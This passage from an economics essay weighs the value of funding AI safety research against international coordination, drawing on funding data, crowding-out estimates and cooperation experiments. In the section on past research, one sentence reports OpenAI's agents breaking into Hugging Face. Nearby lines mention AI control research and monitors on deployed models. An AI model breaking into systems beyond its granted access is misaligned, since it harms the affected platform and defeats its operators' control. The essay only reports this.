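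| Agreement only | $4 billion | $52 billion |
| Persuasion only | $10 billion | $83 billion |
| Both | $40 billion | $109 billion |

Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion closes less than a quarter of the funding gap but achieves about three quarters of the gain, because the first extra dollars do the most good. An agreement between governments that underrate the danger adds only $3 billion. For the donor with $10 million and crowding out of 0.2, the break-even probability based on a single year of the higher spending is about 0.35 percentage points for persuasion and 0.58 points for an agreement, if all the money is additional and well spent.

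The ranking reverses if governments estimate the value of safety spending more accurately. If they already spend $5 billion because they put that value at half its true level, an agreement alone brings a net gain of about $40 billion a year, compared with about $23 billion for persuasion alone. Coordination work is therefore most valuable, relative to persuasion, among governments that already take the danger seriously.

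Persuasion is also difficult. Shulman and Thornley point out that people struggle to grasp the size of a global catastrophe, and that someone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden but gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain while most voters don't know about the risks. A donor can fund campaigns and better evidence about the danger and the remedies without needing a rival state's consent.

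Persuasion can also reduce the second part of the shortfall slightly. Shulman and Thornley want cost-benefit tests to include what citizens would pay for moral reasons, such as protecting foreigners or future generations. In the calculation above, if Americans valued benefits to foreigners at a tenth of what those foreigners would themselves pay, the United States would spend $13 billion instead of $10 billion, leaving most of this part of the shortfall to be closed by an agreement.

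### How effective is the spending?

All these results depend on how much each dollar lowers the risk, which the studies assume. In Jones's baseline, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by about 0.00012 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers it by 0.0025 percentage points per $10 billion, which is about 20 times Jones's figure, or by 100 times Jones's figure on their preferred estimate. If $10 billion of AI safety work were only as effective as in Jones's baseline, it would fail Shulman and Thornley's test by a factor of about 12.

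The comparison isn't exact, because the package also covers nuclear war and pandemics. Jones's formula may also be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, because it treats them as almost exactly as useful per dollar as the next few hundred billion, whereas logarithmic returns would make them far more useful. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining 1,000 worlds consistent with what we know. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That claim seems modest, but they give no data that would rule out a figure of one in 20,000.

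*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates much larger effects. It models a laboratory that moves computing power from its customers to safety research, reducing the services customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5%. In the model, doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. These estimates are not conclusive because they depend on an assumed relationship between computing power and safety knowledge. Extra computing power adds relatively little if much of that knowledge would arrive without it.

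*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic doubt by pointing out that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. The cost-benefit argument can allow for this doubt, because it needs only a probability of harm. But in the corrected version of Jones's model, someone whose doubts lower their estimate of the risk below 2.4% would spend nothing on safety.

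### The next dollar and cheaper ways to save lives

Removing a risk completely can be worth 10% of consumption even if spending the next billion dollars would not reduce it. Growiec and Prettner estimate the value of complete removal, so their results don't by themselves show that the world spends far too little on safety research. That conclusion also requires evidence that research can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost.

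The value of further spending also depends on what is already in place. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered disease causes an existential catastrophe only if it first infects more than 1,000 people and then escapes control. Each step has a 10% chance, so the risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of the first step, and early detection would halve the chance of the second. Either measure alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, the other would cut it by only 0.25. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to diminish steeply for this reason, but they argue that present spending is so low that the best opportunities remain open. Logarithmic returns would support this argument, because each extra dollar does more good when spending is low.

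Another objection is that governments and donors could save lives more cheaply. If Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and saves 181,500 Americans on average, each life costs about $2.2 million. This is below the $7 million threshold in the government's test, but medical programmes often face a stricter test. One American benchmark for medical care, updated for inflation, is $100,000 per year of healthy life. At that rate, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, so the package barely passes. At the older benchmark of $50,000, a reduction of this size would not justify the whole package, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass.

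Counting foreigners considerably lowers the cost per life saved. A 0.1-point cut in the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 5 million lives on average, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each if the cut is 0.5 points. Malaria prevention can still save lives for less, so a donor who cares equally about everyone alive today cannot assume that safety spending is the better use of money. Such a donor would need to find work more effective than the package as a whole, or give weight to future generations. A government comparing safety research with its other regulations can justify the spending much more easily.

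### Whether greater danger makes societies spend more

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that convincing people the danger is greater could make them less willing to spend on safety. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. If they care about their descendants, they discount it less for this reason, because their children will still enjoy whatever they save. Extinction leaves no descendants, so a higher risk of it makes even these people discount the future more.

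In this model, a society with a constant population that cares about its descendants discounts the future at a rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. A benefit 20 years away counts for 82% of its full value if the risk is 1% a year, and 54% if it is 3%. People who come to believe the risk is higher therefore become less willing to pay for projects with distant benefits, including projects that would prevent extinction.

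The model derives discount rates and doesn't include a decision about spending on prevention, so the size of this effect is unclear. Its direction probably depends on whether the danger lasts. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction every year, it can expect to survive about 100 years, and permanently lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about 11 years. At 2% a year, it can expect to survive 50 years, and the same cut adds fewer than three. If the danger comes only once, a higher risk makes spending more attractive because there is more risk to remove. Jones assumes a one-time danger, and the best share in Jones's model rises from 15.8% to 23.2% when the risk doubles.

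Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to the paradox. If people believe a particular measure will work, they can support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. A campaign that only warns of disaster may therefore do less than one that also offers a credible remedy, which successful safety research could supply. Growiec and Prettner also suggest international coordination on AI safety as a way to build more foresight into public decisions.

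Growing wealth should make governments more willing to pay for safety, because extra consumption matters less to richer people and the future they stand to lose is worth more (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024). In a later version of that paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that technological growth can reduce the total risk over time, partly for this reason and partly by bringing safety technology sooner. Risk may first rise with technology and then fall as society gives up more consumption for safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero if some dangerous technology already exists.

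This mechanism works only if a planner chooses the best policy for everyone. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an earlier form of the argument on the grounds that states may take catastrophic risks for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Wealth also doesn't remove the second part of the shortfall. In the calculation above, doubling the value that every country places on safety raises the self-interested total from $10 billion to $20 billion and the best total from $40 billion to $80 billion, so governments acting alone would still supply only a quarter of the best total.

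## What the funding data show

Funding records supply S, the existing spending in the break-even equation, and give some clues about c, the crowding out. Philanthropic giving is fairly well documented, but it is growing so fast that figures from 2025 are already out of date. Much less is public about company and government spending.

### Who pays for safety research

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 13 funders, whose combined giving was about $570 million in 2025 and is expected to more than triple to $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. If the figures for 2017 and 2025 are comparable, giving grew by about 68% a year between those years.

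More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than the $351 million it committed in all of 2025 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

The 2025 figures for Coefficient Giving differ because they cover different work. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million in technical safety grants, up from $46 million in 2024. The $351 million figure also includes security and field-building, such as training programmes for new researchers. The Bulletin's $409 million figure combines the public records of two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

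In the table below, the total for all donors is an estimate by 80,000 Hours, and the company, government and mixed figures come from the Bulletin.

| Type of funder | Who | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | All donors | Under $5 billion | All years to mid-2026 | AI safety of every kind |
| Philanthropy | The Bulletin's 13 funders | $570 million; $1.85 billion | 2025; expected for 2026 | Research, governance and training |
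| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | $168 million; $351 million; over $1 billion | 2024; 2025; expected for 2026 | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving, technical safety only | $46 million; $157 million | 2024; 2025 | Technical safety research |
| Companies | Nvidia | Computing worth $250 million | Five years from October 2026 | British research on the safety and security of AI agents |
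| Companies | Mercor | $5 million | Announced in September 2026 | Grants to researchers in the US and UK |
| Governments | AI Forge, a US programme | About $1.5 million per award | One year; applications due in November 2026 | University research on interpretability, control and robustness |
| Mixed | The Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Raised by November 2026 | Alignment research |

The company and government rows are single commitments, not totals. Grant trackers leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend running their safety institutes. For example, OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. OpenAI says it also invests heavily in its own safety research, which that figure excludes. S could therefore be much larger than the philanthropic total.

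The estimate of under $5 billion is also rough. 80,000 Hours starts from Coefficient's lifetime giving, which had passed $6 billion by mid-2026, with more than half going to other causes. It notes that no other AI safety funder comes close in size. Trace, a database run by Manifund, the charitable grants platform that also publishes the Bulletin, offers a partial check. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. But these totals include guesses for funders that don't report their grants. For one fund, Manifund estimates a total of $47 million but can itemise only 9% of it.

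Even Coefficient, the largest funder, has big gaps in its public records. The Bulletin found only about $287 million of 2026 grants listed for Coefficient's two main AI funds, although Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion. The records also omitted Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

### Research money and governance money

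Public records do not fully separate funding for technical research from funding for international governance. Technical safety grants made up about 38% of the Bulletin's figure for Coefficient in 2025, but the rest combines policy, training, security and other work. Manifund's database labels grants by cause, but AI assigned most of the labels and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Some grants, such as those for verification research, also serve both purposes.

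The Astralis Foundation is the clearest example of a large funder paying for coordination. It supports safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and governance work in Europe. It plans to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, roughly 5% of the Bulletin's total. The GTR AI Safety Fund, to which a German investor has committed €50 million over three to seven years, lists international agreements and verification among the six areas it supports. The philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories. Only part of Astralis's money is for international cooperation, but other funders pay for some diplomacy within larger governance programmes, so the true share for international work could be above or below 5%. None of these funders reports a separate amount for coordinating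 safety spending.

Even if international coordination receives a small share of funding, an extra dollar may not do much good there, because diplomacy needs officials who are willing to talk, and donors cannot increase their number by spending more.

### Money from AI company shares

Far more philanthropic money may become available. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said that spending 10% of such assets a year would be roughly $40 billion. That is equal to about 6% of all American charitable giving in 2025, which Fortune (2026) puts at $617.2 billion.

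Of the two listings, only Anthropic's has happened. It raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It has also lowered its fundraising targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

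The projection also depends on how fast the new donors spend. If they spent 5% of their assets a year instead of 10%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but donors can take years to turn a pledge into grants, and they may prefer other causes. If the new donors spent 10% a year and gave a twentieth of that to AI safety, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, enough to double the Bulletin's total for 2026.

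Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that if safety funding came from wealth held in AI companies, independent scrutiny of those companies would depend on their value. A fall in share prices could shrink many safety budgets at once. Donors whose wealth comes from other sources can offer steadier money. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees to stay independent.

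Coefficient Giving is spending faster now partly so that organisations have time to hire and plan before this money arrives. The prospect of this money also lowers w for an agreement that pays out late, because private funding may already be plentiful by then.

### What faster growth implies

Under logarithmic returns, growth in philanthropy makes coordination more attractive relative to direct research funding. The earlier example had a donor with $10 million and an agreement that adds $2.5 billion. If S is the Bulletin's total, the break-even probability in that example is 0.83 percentage points at the 2025 level of $570 million. It falls to 0.51 points when S is $1.85 billion, because the next dollar given directly does about a third as much good as it did the year before. Adding the unknown company budgets to S would bring the figure closer to 0.32 points, its value without diminishing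 returns.

These figures assume that returns are logarithmic, which has little direct evidence for AI safety. The nearest thing to a published marginal return is the threshold Coefficient sets for its global health grants. It used to require them to do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In 2026 it lowered the threshold to 1,000 times, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. This fits logarithmic returns, under which the value of the next dollar halves when spending doubles, because Smith reports that Coefficient's total giving is on track for $2 billion in 2026, about double the previous year. But the match could easily be a coincidence, and Coefficient doesn't apply the threshold to AI grants.

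### Whether staff or money is the limit

Several people in the field say it is now shorter of grantmakers than of money. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The Bulletin's $1.85 billion, divided among that many people, comes to between $31 million and $62 million each. While working at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly.

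Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, made the same case in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted under the screen name lukeprog (2026). He expected a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without the extra person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. At the 20% yearly loss from the earlier delay example, holding $30 million for a year wastes the equivalent of $6 million.

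Coefficient has the money to hire but often fills fewer posts than it planned. To fix this, a donor would need to fund something that produces more qualified candidates, such as training, rather than a salary.

These accounts are obviously biased, because Coefficient was recruiting when Muehlhauser wrote and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which recommends grantmaking as a career. Commenters on Muehlhauser's post disputed the argument. Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes assesses grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that could each immediately put another $10 million to good use. Alexander asked why Coefficient couldn't find such organisations if the fund's part-time assessors could do so in a month or two.

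Muehlhauser gave several reasons. Some organisations want money from funders other than Coefficient. Others could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient's staff also lack the time to keep checking whether each grantee has found a use for more money. The second reason implies that the next dollar already does noticeably less good than the average one at some well-known organisations.

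Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, calculated that there are about 28 people working on AI safety per grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker could handle more because many grants are renewals. A Coefficient employee replied that the count leaves out people who would join the field if funded, and that finding them takes far more time than renewing a grant. A third commenter, Buhl, asked why funders don't investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell had the impression that they had begun to do so.

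Small projects, by contrast, are clearly short of money. The Bulletin reports that grantmaking.ai, Manifund's new initiative, received 581 applications in 2026 and divided $1 million among 33 of them. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing in that round. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million. Coefficient could easily afford that, but its staff would have to assess dozens of tiny grants. A small donor who trusts the reviewers could fund some of these projects with little risk of displacing a large funder's money, so c would be close to zero. Giving the same sum to a funder that already has unspent money would add almost nothing this year. The small donor still faces what 80,000 Hours calls adverse selection, since other funders may have had good reasons to pass.

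A large funder with plenty of money but too few staff should also compare research with coordination by the good done per hour of a grantmaker's time, rather than per dollar. Suppose that arranging a $10 million coordination grant takes as many hours as placing $100 million in research grants. The coordination grant then has to match $80 million of additional research instead of $8 million, and the break-even probability in the original example rises from 0.32 to 3.2 percentage points. Coordination grants may well be slow to arrange. Muehlhauser says that creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants, and that specialist posts, such as one for a China expert, usually require several years' experience.

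### Buying research with computing power

A field that is short of researchers can still use more money if it can buy computing power instead of labour. Resolution plans to do this with semi-automated research, in which AI systems do much of the reasoning and people guide it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution will use the computing power for AI models' reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not to train large models.

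Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical work offers more ways to check an answer than experiments that aim for a better score. A laboratory that runs thousands of AI researchers needs a way to check their results and discard mistakes. If people have to read every result, research can again go only as fast as they read.

The effect on returns depends on how well computing can replace people. If research output is proportional to the square root of staff and the square root of computing, four times the computing only doubles the output of a fixed staff. If AI systems can do the whole job, four times the computing gives four times the output. If a field depends entirely on a few people's judgement, extra computing adds nothing. Alignment research probably includes work of all three kinds.

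Automation would raise the value of large sums most, so it would favour agreements. With S at $1.85 billion and logarithmic returns, the agreement in the earlier example is worth about $1.6 billion in today's research dollars. If computing removed the diminishing returns, the agreement would be worth the full $2.5 billion, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.51 to 0.32 points. A $10 million gift would gain much less because it is too small to run into diminishing returns.

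It is too early to know how much safety research a grant can buy this way. Resolution plans to ask other funders for larger sums once it shows that semi-automated research works, so for now the grant pays for a test of the idea. Other funders are making similar bets. Nvidia is donating computing instead of cash, and Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

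### What past research has achieved

The best-documented results of past grants are people and organisations. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now takes several groups a year of around 100 each. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security. But MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many of those fellows might have entered the field anyway.

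Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that Coefficient funds, helped develop AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. Berger told Smith that such expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient has an interest in making that claim, but few other funders were paying for this work when it began.

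None of these data measure how much research has lowered the risk. The most direct evidence is an October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

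If METR is right, a decade of safety research explains little of the low risk from these particular models. The research may still prove valuable, because models with limited capabilities don't seriously test safeguards. It would matter most when models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can yet observe how well the methods will work then. METR's finding therefore lowers the estimate of what past research has achieved, but it is weak evidence about v, the future fall in risk per dollar.

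Interpretability has a mixed record. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's update that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is working better, and tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

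A developer has adopted this safety research, while many methods are never adopted. The case also shows why funders can misjudge a research programme, because anyone who judged interpretability in advance by its chance of completely explaining networks would have missed its most useful product so far. The research took place inside a company with its own reasons to pay for it, so it is a poor guide to what a donor's next dollar would add.

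### Why totals hide the value of the next dollar

Total funding for AI safety doesn't show how much good the next dollar would do. If funding triples in a year, the next dollar may do as much good as before, because funders found three times as many equally good projects, or far less, because they accepted much weaker ones.

Averages are also misleading because the best grants pull them up. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grants were far above its funding threshold once a founder and a plan existed. It would have funded those grants anyway, so extra money would not have improved them.

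Shared funding makes it harder to tell how much each funder added. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five main supporters for one safety research organisation in 2025, including Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Accurate grant records can show what each funder gave, but they cannot show how much it added, because the others might have given more if it had refused.

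Records of individual applications could show much more if a funder scored every application and later compared the projects just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a difference in what they produce would mostly come from the money. The endorsed projects that grantmaking.ai left unfunded would be a good place to start. If 20 of the 58 found the same amount elsewhere within a year, a gift to a typical one would have had a c of about 0.34, as long as the replacement money would otherwise have done equal good.

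Staff shortages allow another comparison. If some good proposals wait six months only because no grantmaker is free, the funder can compare them with similar proposals that got a quick answer and estimate the effect of the delay. A third comparison is between Resolution's performance before and after it receives the conditional $52 million, which would give some idea of what additional computing and staff achieve. That comparison would be less reliable, because the AI systems Resolution uses will also have improved in the meantime.

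All these methods need a measure of success, and AI safety has no equivalent of deaths prevented. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Independent reviewers could rate the projects' output without knowing which projects received money, and check whether developers use that output. Funders could evaluate research grants this way within a year or two. For coordination grants, they could learn from the same records whether a dialogue found other funding, but not whether it changed the odds of an agreement, because there are too few agreements to compare.

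## Experiments and natural experiments on giving and cooperation

A donor needs data to estimate c, the crowding out, because theory alone doesn't settle its size. Until safety funders follow up the projects they reject, the closest evidence comes from American charities, fundraising letters and publicly funded research in defence and medicine. The evidence on coordination comes from laboratory games that test when people will pay jointly to prevent a disaster.

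### Grants to charities

When a charity receives a government grant, private donations may fall because donors decide it needs less from them or because it asks them less often. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002 to separate these effects. Most of the charities provided social services such as housing and food. Simply comparing grants with donations is misleading because an event such as a hurricane raises both. Andreoni and Payne therefore used only the variation in grants that they could predict from the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which should affect government money but not private generosity.

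The simple comparison shows no crowding out. With the correction, a $1,000 grant lowers private donations by about $757. The charity cuts its fundraising by $141 and, because each dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.64, loses nearly $800 in donations. Donors give about $41 more, perhaps because they take the grant as a sign of quality. The charity also keeps the $141 it would have spent on fundraising, so it ends up with about $385 more for its work, which makes c about 0.62.

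This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall in donations of about 18% to 134% of the grant. It also depends on which charities are in the sample. Crowding out of donations is 55% when crime and legal charities are excluded. It is 126% when environmental charities are added to the original sample, but leaving out 368 conservation groups reduces it to 72%.

When crowding out comes from reduced fundraising, a donor can limit it by requiring the recipient to keep raising money as before, and c should then fall to about zero. Andreoni and Payne suggest a similar rule for government grants, under which charities would have to match part of the grant with new private donations.

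A safety laboratory with a few large funders may not apply to a second foundation once the first has funded it. The second foundation can then give its money to another safety project. Crowding out may therefore be much larger at one laboratory than across the whole field, and the figure for the field is the one to use in the break-even equation.

### Lead gifts and matching

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested matching offers on 50,083 past donors to an American civil liberties group. A third received an ordinary fundraising letter. The rest received a letter saying that another member would add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar they gave. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22% and donations per letter by 19%, not counting the match. Offering $3 worked no better than offering $1.

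Suppose ordinary letters would bring in $100. With a one-for-one match, donors give $119 and the matching donor pays another $119, so the match drew in an extra $19 and c is −19/119, or about −0.16. At three for one, the matching donor pays $357 for the same extra $19, and c is only −0.05. Nearly all of the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush, where the offer raised giving by 55%. This is surprising for a liberal group and suggests that other donors could respond quite differently.

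Karlan and List's ordinary letter did not mention a large donor, so part of the effect may come from learning that someone had already committed money. Huck and Rasul (2010) tested this in *Matched Fundraising*, where 14,000 customers of the Bavarian State Opera each received one of four letters about a music project for disadvantaged children.

| What the letter said about a large donor | Average gift | Average received with the match |
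|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €74 | €74 |
| The donor is giving €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| The donor will add 50 cents to each euro, up to €60,000 | €101 | €151 |
| The donor will add one euro to each euro, up to €60,000 | €92 | €185 |

Between 3.5% and 4.2% of people responded, with no significant difference between the letters that mentioned a donor. Announcing the donor raised gifts by 78%, and matching then lowered them. If Huck and Rasul had compared only the first and last letters, they would have concluded that matching raises gifts by 24%.

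The amount a lead gift draws in from other donors depends on how many people hear about it. If the opera had announced the €60,000 in all 25,000 letters it sent that month, and 3.5% of recipients had each given €58 more, the gift would have drawn in about €50,000, making c about −0.84. With 2,500 letters, c would be only −0.08. A grant to a little-known safety laboratory is probably closer to the 2,500-letter case.

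These results count against the matching offer to governments described earlier. In the public-good model, a 50-cent match raises total spending by half, and governments pay as much as before. In the opera experiment, the same match raised the sum received per gift by only 14%, because people gave less themselves. Huck and Rasul advise charities to announce a lead gift rather than use it as a match, if the lead donor allows it. In the model this would be a mistake, because governments that already pay would offset the gift. Their advice therefore fits a pooled fund better if governments are not yet paying and doubt the fund's quality.

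Matching donations works better in some places than in others. Huck reports in *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, where donors were poorer and more sensitive to price.

### Public money and company research

Companies might do less research if the government paid for more of it. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* with data on 26 industries across OECD countries over 23 years, and on 12,586 French firms. They used changes in defence budgets, which follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks and affect aerospace far more than textiles. These changes shift public research money between industries for reasons largely unrelated to how well each industry is doing.

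A 10% rise in public research funding led companies in the industry to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. French firms added about €0.85 of their own for each extra euro they received, a c of −0.85. In the American aerospace industry, $3.0 billion of defence research funding led companies to spend an estimated $1.9 billion more of their own money, or about 64 cents per dollar.

At the average budgets in the OECD data, the same percentages imply $6 of company money for every public dollar. The figure is so high because company research budgets in those data are many times larger than public ones. AI companies also spend far more on AI research than governments do, so applying the percentages to AI would give an even larger and less believable figure.

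Companies may have added money because public funds paid for laboratories and skills that also served their commercial work. Interpretability or reliability research might attract company money in the same way. Some of that money would probably go to making models more capable, so a donor should not count all of it as safety spending.

Public grants can also fail to add research if they only raise the pay of a fixed number of researchers. In Moretti and colleagues' simple comparisons, the number of researchers grew more than their pay did, but the more reliable method was too imprecise to confirm this. Grants may add fewer researchers in AI safety in the short run, because the field needs people with rarer skills.

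When one country's government paid for more research, companies in the same industry in other countries generally did more too. Research that companies paid for themselves had no effect on companies abroad or led them to do less. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because public funders require open publication or support more basic work. If so, an agreement on safety spending could draw in extra company money abroad, provided that its members publish their results. These findings cover only companies, so they don't test the neutrality theorem's prediction about governments.

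Medical research gives a cleaner comparison. At the US National Institutes of Health, each institute funds applications in order of their score until its budget runs out. Luck largely decides who is funded near the cut-off, so some research areas get more money than expected and others less. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses this chance variation to estimate that an extra $10 million for a research area leads to 2.7 more company patents, net of any company research the grants displaced. This estimate doesn't give a value for c, because patents don't measure how much companies spent, but it is hard to reconcile with complete crowding out.

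Half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so judging these grants only by their stated aims would miss much of their benefit.

### A plausible range for c

The table applies these estimates to the original example, in which a donor has $10 million and an agreement would add $2.5 billion of research.

| Evidence | c | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities, which then raise less money | 0.62 | 0.15 points |
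| The same grants if the charities had kept up their fundraising | −0.04 | 0.42 points |
| A one-for-one match by letter | −0.16 | 0.46 points |
| Defence grants to French firms | −0.85 | 0.74 points |

For a gift to a non-profit safety laboratory, a range of −0.2 to 0.6 seems reasonable. The 0.2 used in the original example is in the middle of this range. The range leaves out the defence figure because a non-profit has no profits to invest alongside a grant. The break-even probability is then between 0.16 and 0.48 percentage points. With diminishing returns and a five-year delay, the earlier estimate of 1.8 points becomes a range of 0.9 to 2.7.

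The remaining uncertainty about c changes the answer by a factor of three. Uncertainty about how much of a pledge is additional and well spent can easily change it by a factor of five, so a donor would learn more by studying past pledges than by refining the estimate of c. The range applies to typical gifts, not to gifts for projects that a large funder was about to pay for.

### Paying together to avoid a disaster

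Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game in 2008 to study how groups respond to a shared danger. Six players start with €40 each and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. Otherwise, they all lose that money with a probability they know from the start.

A player who contributes a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group reaches its target. If nobody contributes, a player keeps €4 on average when the chance of disaster is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Groups generally failed at the two lower probabilities, and only half reached the target at 90%, even though cooperating would clearly have left them better off.

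In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in an experiment that players generally cooperated when they knew the threshold, but that cooperation broke down when the threshold was uncertain. In a later experiment, they tested how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to break down. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the later experiment's design. Groups of ten people bought chips, some costing €0.10 and others €1, and each chip paid €0.05 to every player. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

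The payoffs explain why uncertainty about the threshold does so much harm. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group gains when someone buys it, but no player has a selfish reason to do so.

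| Threshold | Value of another €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Between the second and third rows, the value of a chip falls below its price and success drops to zero. Each row has only ten groups, so the 40% is four groups.

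### Whether measuring the danger would help

Nobody knows how much safety work would be enough to prevent an AI disaster, so these results seem to favour research that makes the danger measurable. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 had no effect, and players cooperated only when it shrank to ten.

Their groups also knew the range from the start, whereas research would narrow it over time. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people, mostly young adults, at an Australian university. They used Milinski's game with dollars instead of euros, and players who missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156,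 and others that it was between $108 and $132.

The wider range made little difference. Groups that received it contributed $109.40 on average, compared with $101.40 for groups that received no warning. The narrower range increased cooperation. It also made disaster less common, but that reduction was not statistically reliable. A late warning therefore seems to help only if it is quite precise. Estimates of AI risk differ by far more than 10%, and it isn't clear what unit anyone would use to measure the threshold.

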